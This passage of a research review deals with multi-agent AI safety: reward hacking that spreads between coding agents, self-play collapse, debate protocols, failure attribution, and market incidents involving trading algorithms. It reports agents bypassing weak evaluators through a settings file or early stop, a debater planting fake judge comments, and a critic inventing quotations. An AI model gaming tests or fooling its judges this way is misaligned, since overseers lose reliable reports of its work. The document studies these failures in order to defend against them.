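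| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

The same ten examples led Claude Opus 4.7 to cheat in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Hu and colleagues point out that a target must be able and willing to copy a trick, so a low rate can mean good alignment or poor skill. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate probably reflects unwillingness. The settings-file trick spread more than the early-stop trick, perhaps because the file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup that a team would reuse.

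A model that rarely cheated in one situation could cheat more in another. Given ten examples from the settings-file source, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 24.9% of cases where its first attempt failed and the evaluator returned the error messages. That figure covers only those cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. Llama 3.3 70B did not copy the settings file from code on its first attempts, but it cheated on 16.0% of tasks when a plan told it how, and on 40.9% when the planner could revise the plan after each failure. Claude Opus 4.7 was far more likely to copy code than to follow a cheating plan.

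The strategy can also move from one role to another. The sources had learned to cheat only as programmers, yet when the settings-file source acted as planner, 68.1% of its plans proposed using the settings file. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, no target cheated on more than 1.0% of tasks.

### When cheating grows along a chain

Hu and colleagues then removed the source after the first step. In a chain of six agents built on the same model, the first agent read the source's passing submissions, the second read the first agent's, and so on. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. The team therefore ran chains on hard tasks, which the model had solved honestly in at most four of eight attempts. In several of these chains, the agents kept cheating after the source was removed.

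With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the early-stop bypass, cheating became more common along the chain. Reasons for the bypass also appeared more often in the code comments and became more persuasive. Qwen3-235B cheated in 87.1% of its submissions when given ten examples from the sixth agent, compared with 15.6% when given ten from the original source.

A theorem in the same work gives the condition for growth. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing submissions of agent $t$, and $k$ the number of examples that the next agent reads. If $x_t$ is small, the chance that one of the examples is a hack is about $kx_t$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that the next agent cheats after seeing exactly one hack, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes without a confirmed hack after seeing none. About $kx_t\theta_1$ of its attempts are then hacks and about $u_0$ are other passes, so

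$$x_{t+1}\approx \mathcal R\,x_t,\qquad \mathcal R=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

A small share of hacks grows if $\mathcal R>1$ and shrinks if $\mathcal R<1$. The proof assumes that the examples are random draws, that agents never cheat without seeing a hack, and that their response probabilities stay fixed.

Suppose each agent reads five examples and has a 10% chance of copying any one hack among them. If agents pass 25% of tasks without cheating, $\mathcal R=5\times0.1/0.25=2$, and a 1% share of hacks grows to 2% and then 4%. If they pass 80% without cheating, they are just as likely to copy a hack they read but produce more honest solutions, so $\mathcal R=0.625$ and the share falls from 1% to about 0.6% and then 0.4%.

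For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the team estimated $\mathcal R$ at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example came with a justification, and below 1 when it did not. The persuasive comments therefore seem to raise $\mathcal R$ above 1. They also become more common along the chain, which weakens the assumption of fixed response probabilities.

The team tested dilution by adding genuine solutions to what each agent could pass on. The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing once these made up about 53% of the candidates. In the experiment, cheating grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This supports the theorem for one model and one bypass. Even when $\mathcal R$ is below 1, the share of hacks may still grow if it is already large.

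### Task routing and code review

Cheating can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. In another experiment, an orchestrator, the agent that hands out tasks, chose among four programmers. It could see each programmer's earlier submissions and pass rate on the weak evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the cheating programmer more often than an untrained version of the same model did in the same position. This also happened when they had no information about cost or model size. In a team that shares its code, assigning more work to the cheating programmer would give the other agents more hacks to read.

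Hacks could also survive when an agent merged four candidate solutions into one. Claude Opus 4.7, with the early-stop source, delivered a hack in 42.7% of cases where none of the three honest programmers had passed the weak evaluator. When at least one had passed, no merging agent delivered a hack in more than 0.9% of cases. As in the chains, honest solutions that passed were the best protection, and these are least common on the hardest tasks.

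Hu and colleagues tested code review with the cheating planner. Asking the programmer to check its own work before submitting it reduced cheating for every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifiers, which accept or reject each submission, blocked most hacks. Most verifiers let more hacks through when told that the submission had passed all tests, so the weak evaluator's mistake also made the review less effective.

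The theorem shows how good a verifier must be. If it accepts hacks with probability $a_H$ and other passing submissions with probability $a_N$, it changes the growth factor to

$$\mathcal R_{\text{gate}}=\mathcal R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}.$$

At the estimate of 3.40, a verifier stops a small share of hacks from growing if it accepts hacks less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing submissions. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the limit is 16%. However, the verifiers that accepted few or no hacks also rejected some genuine solutions, which would otherwise have helped dilute the hacks.

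Repairing the evaluator may take less effort. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested single agents on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Simple changes to the environment, such as hiding the grader's files, cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without reducing task success. A repair closes only the loopholes that developers know about, as with the simulators in hide-and-seek, so Hu and colleagues also recommend treating code, memories and plans from other agents as untrusted.

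### Imitation without joint training

The targets in these experiments imitated what they read, but their weights never changed. A target that cheats on one task does not carry the trick over to the next unless it again reads code, memories or plans that contain it. The sources were also frozen, so the experiments did not involve co-learners. The targets still changed their behaviour in response to what they read, like the frozen player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

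The comparison with untrained planners is good evidence that the sources caused the cheating. But the rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary software teams. The researchers gave the sources knowledge of the bypasses, rewarded them through a weak evaluator, and told the targets that the examples had passed. They studied only Python tasks and three known bypasses.

Testing a model alone can miss reward hacking that spreads between agents. Claude Opus 4.7 never cheated with an honest planner, but it cheated in most of its submissions after reading ten submissions from the settings-file source. Thaman found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models working alone, but those rates only describe how each model behaves under those conditions. A teammate's hacked code is a distributional shift for the target model, and it leads to reward hacking.

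### Training a task-setter and a solver together

Some language models are trained jointly, mostly through self-play between a task-setter and a solver. The task-setter writes a problem, the solver tries it several times, and a program checks the answers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, for example, training one model to both plant and repair software bugs raised its scores on two benchmarks by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points.

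The solver earns reward for correct answers. If $s$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, a common reward for the task-setter, as *CompassPlay* (2026) describes it, is

$$r=1-s\qquad\text{for } 0<s<1.$$

Tasks that are impossible or always solved don't earn this reward. A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. If the solver improves and gets it right in six, the same task earns only 0.25, so the task-setter has to set a harder one. Each role is therefore non-stationary for the other, which has benefits. In *Search Self-play* (2025), training both roles together worked better than training either one against a fixed partner. A solver trained alone began to overfit because its tasks stopped getting harder.

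However, the task-setter earns this reward for difficulty, whether or not the task teaches the solver anything. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such training for much longer than earlier work had, on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The task-setter learned to produce long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of them had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or". The solver solved these problems at the right rate, but they did not help it with the 3,323 problems it was meant to learn to solve.

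As a remedy, Bailey and colleagues asked the task-setter for a simpler problem related to a specific unsolved one, and added a third role, the Guide, which scores how relevant and clearly stated each new problem is. The task-setter's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score, so a convoluted problem earns little however hard it is. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion did in four attempts at each. To make the Guide work, the researchers had to read the problems from a long trial run, identify flaws and rewrite the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

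The best strategy for a task-setter may be useless to the solver, whereas in zero-sum games such as chess, more self-play is expected to help. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* theoretically analyzes its own game, in which the task-setter gets the most reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. The task-setter could reach that rate with a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which would teach the solver nothing. It could also keep setting one kind of task, such as multiplication, and add digits whenever the solver improves. The paper doesn't report that its model did either, but when given a simple instruction to plant bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes. To prevent such strategies, the paper proposes basing tasks on varied real code and keeping the task-setter close to its initial instructions.

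The solver can hack its reward too. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a learned reward model scored the solver's answers to general requests, and the task-setter got a higher reward when the score was low. In some runs, training degenerated into what the team called "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even where that clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score from a frozen copy of the original model to both roles' rewards, and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. In their benchmark, which used a different reward model, the quality score made little difference. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model when trained with the quality score and 40.1% when trained without it.

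### Collapse when bad tasks enter training

The two roles can also settle on wrong answers that satisfy the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse*, with a 4-billion-parameter model in both roles. The task-setter wrote a short program with an input, and the solver predicted the output. The solver earned reward for the correct output in some runs and for agreement among its 16 answers to the same question in others, measured as the share that matched.

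The team also ran the experiment with and without a filter that let a program into the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a very simple artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The ranges in the table cover different rewards for the task-setter.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
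|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | on | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, a solver with the agreement reward learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 answers matched, it had the maximum reward and nothing more to learn. The reward for correct outputs failed in Python because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, which made the reward uninformative. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but in their own experiments with the simple language, a reward for correct outputs was enough to prevent collapse.

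In two runs without the filter, the solver had the agreement reward and only the task-setter's reward differed. The two agents collapsed faster when the task-setter's reward used the true outputs than when it relied on the task-setter's own claims. The better reward sped up the collapse because it led the task-setter to write cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to agree with itself.

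A slightly leaky filter did damage that was hard to see. When it let in 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate test questions barely changed. When it let in 40%, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%. But the average across several kinds of test was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%, so a supervisor who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. With a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's programs got into the data late in training, and learning stalled.

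### Training the reward model along with the policy

The remedies above depend on something that does not learn along with the two roles, such as the Guide, the frozen copy or the filter. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, instead let the reward model learn during training, because a policy can exploit a fixed one. Each training step for mathematical problems updates both models:

1. The policy writes several answers, the reward model scores them against a reference answer, and the policy moves towards the answers with higher scores.
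2. A rule-based checker picks out an answer that is correct. Another language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong result, and the checker confirms that it is wrong.
3. The reward model learns to score the correct answer above the wrong one.

If $R$ is the reward model's score, $o_+$ the correct answer and $o_-$ the wrong one, the third step minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(o_+)-R(o_-)\big),$$

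where $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct answer scores much higher.

*Cooper* still relies on a fixed checker. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers that the checker accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers. Because its acceptances are reliable, Hong and colleagues use it to choose examples of correct answers and leave the scoring of all other answers to the reward model. They report that the method reduced reward hacking, though average accuracy rose by only 0.54% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

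The reward agent proposed in 2016 was more ambitious, since it would search for exploits itself. In *Cooper*, the wrong examples are altered versions of correct answers, so they may not resemble the answers with which the policy exploits the reward model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to searching for exploits. It trains a task-setter with a fast predictor of whether a task has the right difficulty, instead of running the solver each time. Tasks that the predictor rates highly but the solver fails become negative examples for training the next version of the predictor.

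## Language-model experiments: using agents to supervise agents

Adding agents makes scalable oversight harder, because a supervisor has more behaviour to check and must work out which agent caused a failure. But agents can do some of the checking. In the coding experiments, for example, verifier agents blocked most hacks.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can trace a failure to its source. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of language-model agents that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled every team except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with separate jobs, such as browsing the web or reading files.

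The annotations follow a precise definition of cause. An error is decisive if the team would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps followed correctly from there. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of decisive errors in a log $\tau$, each written as an agent $i$ and a step $t$, the earliest one counts as the cause:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t.$$

Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

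The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of team, and over runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
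|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log lets the model compare the agents, but this method did worse than chance at finding the decisive step. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps. A combined method used the whole log to identify the agent and then searched only that agent's steps. It found 12.3% of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's logs, but used almost nine times as much text as reading each log once. The methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the agent most often at fault, which gives a developer a place to start.

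Researchers later trained models for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, which was trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that traces how an error spreads through a log. It identified the right step more often than the methods it was compared with, but every method in that comparison was much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

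Newer datasets avoid the need to infer the cause afterwards. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro were produced by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives reliable labels for failures with a single cause, but accidents among several agents often have more than one. If a floor warps only when two robots mop it on the same morning, changing either robot's action would prevent the damage, but under the earliest-error rule, the blame falls on whichever robot mopped first. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds its whole test around multiple perspectives on a failure.

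### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using one agent to expose another's mistakes. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by self-play.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, without having to think of the passport problem or compare every destination.

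If Irving and colleagues are right that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," each agent's best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Neither agent has to argue for a falsehood, since both are allowed to give the same answer.

A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows how much debate could help a judge. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one agent proposes answers, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check. If two agents debate perfectly, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

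Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round and, after 40 rounds, whether the single remaining number is prime.

Irving and colleagues call such results analogies because they assume perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. In their own, much simpler experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They also worried that training might cycle, because once both agents are honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and lying would work again.

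### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens when he can't. This problem had come up in experiments, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both agents can use a fast test to see that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method does that efficiently. He has to guess a range, and he will probably guess wrong and lose.

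*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates that an honest agent can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short format but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw:

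1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
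4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate. The stakes grow with each round, so that an honest Alice can recover what she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob can reject the main claim without locating the flaw by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, human judgement supports her nine times in ten. She gains 0.1 when it does and loses 0.9 when it doesn't, so on average she gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

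Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with effort comparable to Alice's, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't usefully exploit. But his effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round must have few of them.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but together they reverse the conclusion. The proof that honesty is the better strategy therefore requires the argument to be stable. If Bob's error on each subclaim is at most $\epsilon$, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\,\epsilon$, where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. The ten-part argument has $\rho=10$. If two thirds of published studies support a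 drug, the claim that most do has $\rho=4$, however many studies there are.

With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can count on an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

For three levels, this is 1/256 if $\rho=4$ and 1/10,000 if $\rho=10$. If Alice can find only unstable ways to divide a correct argument, the protocol rejects the argument, which makes debate less useful but doesn't cause the protocol to accept a false one. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the original definition of stability. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, but learning agents don't always reach one.

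### Experiments with fixed debaters

Early tests of debate with language models gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

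Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

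| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was enough.

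### Training with debate

These debaters had not trained against the judge, so they had no opportunity to learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters against the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model supplies the reward. A single Gemini model learned to play both Alice, who solved mathematical problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed frozen. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, for example, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

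Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
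| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak when Alice trained with Bob, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Bob could hack the judge too. In early runs, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable again, although both agents still used capital letters and bold type to persuade it. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with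 spurious objections.

Bob, the critic, had to keep learning for the method to work, since frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. But when Alice and Bob both learn, they could cycle endlessly, a risk Irving and colleagues had raised. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles when they paired versions of Alice and Bob from nearby stages of training. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because its errors are definite. On questions of taste or values, a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive bad argument from a good one.

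### Judges that learn and errors that agents share

A frozen judge's behaviour can still change when the solutions it reads change. As Alice trained without a critic, changes in her solutions caused the judge's written evaluations to shrink from about 3,000 words to 500 and become more superficial.

Training the judge as well would let it correct its weaknesses, but it would need a reliable source of correct verdicts. Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct answers in two separate experiments. In one, he soon learned to judge solutions accurately. In the other, his reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth, and he made slow progress. A judge that learned from the correct answers would probably improve too, but oversight is most needed where nobody has those answers. A judge that learned instead to agree with the debaters could end up like the solver that was rewarded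 for agreeing with itself and gave the same answer every time. The debaters' game would also change as the judge learned, so the guarantees for a fixed game would no longer apply.

Errors that the judge and critic share are harder to correct. Suppose a judge and a critic each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, only 4% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 20% get past both and the critic adds nothing. Training can make this worse, since Alice earns reward for any false solution that the judge accepts. Even a critic that recognises a flaw gains little from pointing it out if the judge is sure it isn't one. In each pairing in the table of fixed debaters, both models came from the same developer, and Alice, Bob and their judge were all Gemini models. These experiments therefore don't show how much a critic with different training would help.

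*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. After a debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Listening to a single adviser didn't help.

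Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models started with much higher accuracy than the people did, so they had less room to improve.

With weighted votes, adding human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. When similar models discussed a case, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. In panels of different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon an incorrect answer. This suggests that the variety of judges matters more than their number, as one would expect if similar models make similar mistakes.

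### Large teams with an independent checker

A proof checker doesn't miss the same errors a language model does. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used 1,000 agents to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and had general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. The proof took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days, but it also used an older model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the extra agents.

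The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs because one false step can invalidate the whole argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to Lean. The checker also limits the harm from a shared database, which could otherwise spread a bad proof as the coding agents' shared memory spread hacks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean also doesn't check what else the agents do on their computers, so a team still needs safety controls even if its product can be checked perfectly.

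A large proof also suits a team because agents can prove many of its parts separately. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 configurations of agents and found that teams did much better on tasks that can be divided this way, but worse on tasks whose steps depend on one another. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave groups of agents 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game, a project with many such dependencies. Coordination was much harder on this project, and no program like Lean can certify that a game works as its players would want.

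## Field evidence: pricing and trading algorithms

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents and could measure what each one was rewarded for. In real markets, companies run automated pricing and trading programs against one another, and usually nobody outside a company knows its program's objective.

### The Amazon book listing

In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the sellers' rules by watching the prices change. About once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If $b_t$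 is bordeebook's price in round $t$, then

$$b_{t+1}=1.270589\times 0.9983\times b_t\approx 1.2684\,b_t .$$

The product of the two multipliers is greater than one, so both prices rise by about 27% per round. Starting from the first price that the laboratory saw, the rules give:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 2 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 3 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
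| 4 | $3,530,662 | $4,486,020 |

Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 for bordeebook, within two dollars of the figure in the third row. Eight rounds later, the price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook then cut its own to $134.97. At an increase of 27% per round, a book that starts at $100 reaches that peak in about 52 rounds.

Both programs followed fixed rules, so interaction alone was enough to cause the spiral. Each rule also made some sense by itself. Profnath's rule slightly undercut a competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Against a competitor whose price stays at $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and those prices would not change, so testing either program this way would have found no fault.

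This is accidental steering in Manheim's sense, and neither seller could have wanted it. It did little harm beyond a probable lost sale, and a simple price ceiling in either program would have stopped it.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The main steps, in Eastern time, were:

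1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however short the time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41 to 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.
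3. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in these seconds.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.
5. In the stock market, many firms' automated systems had stopped trading because prices had moved past preset limits. With few buyers or sellers left, some orders met placeholder quotes, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

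The fund's program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, but the proxy failed because other programs' trading inflated it. At a rate of 9%, the program would sell another 2,430 contracts in response to those 27,000 alone, about twelve times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed. The failure resembles the bleach example from 2016, except that here other agents caused the measure to stop serving its purpose. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

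The shutdowns in the stock market show how safety rules designed for one agent can fail when many agents follow them. It is sensible for each firm to stop trading when conditions look unfamiliar, but when many firms stopped together, buyers disappeared. The five-second pause in the E-mini stopped everyone at once, so no one had to sell into a market that others had left.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the transactions of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on that day and the three days before. It classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These accounts never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the fund's sale. As prices fell, the relationship between holdings and prices changed significantly for slower intermediaries but not for the high-frequency traders. The fast programs therefore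 seem to have contributed to the crash without malfunctioning or changing strategy. A 2014 version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

The cause remains disputed. Many people criticised the official account, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, contested it (Fortune, 2016). In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes his admissions. One of his programs ran for more than four hours that day, and its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the exchange's book. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall.

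Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (*The Flash Crash*, 2016) consider it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash. Sarao kept them several steps away from the current price, and orders that far away had little or no measurable effect on later prices. Their simulation supports the official explanation that a large, fast sale hit an already unsettled market. They also found that reports of trades in a major share fund arrived up to 90 seconds late during the fall, but could not tell whether the delay was a cause or a symptom. Menkveld and Yueshen (*The Flash Crash*, 2019) offer suggestive evidence for another factor, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned.

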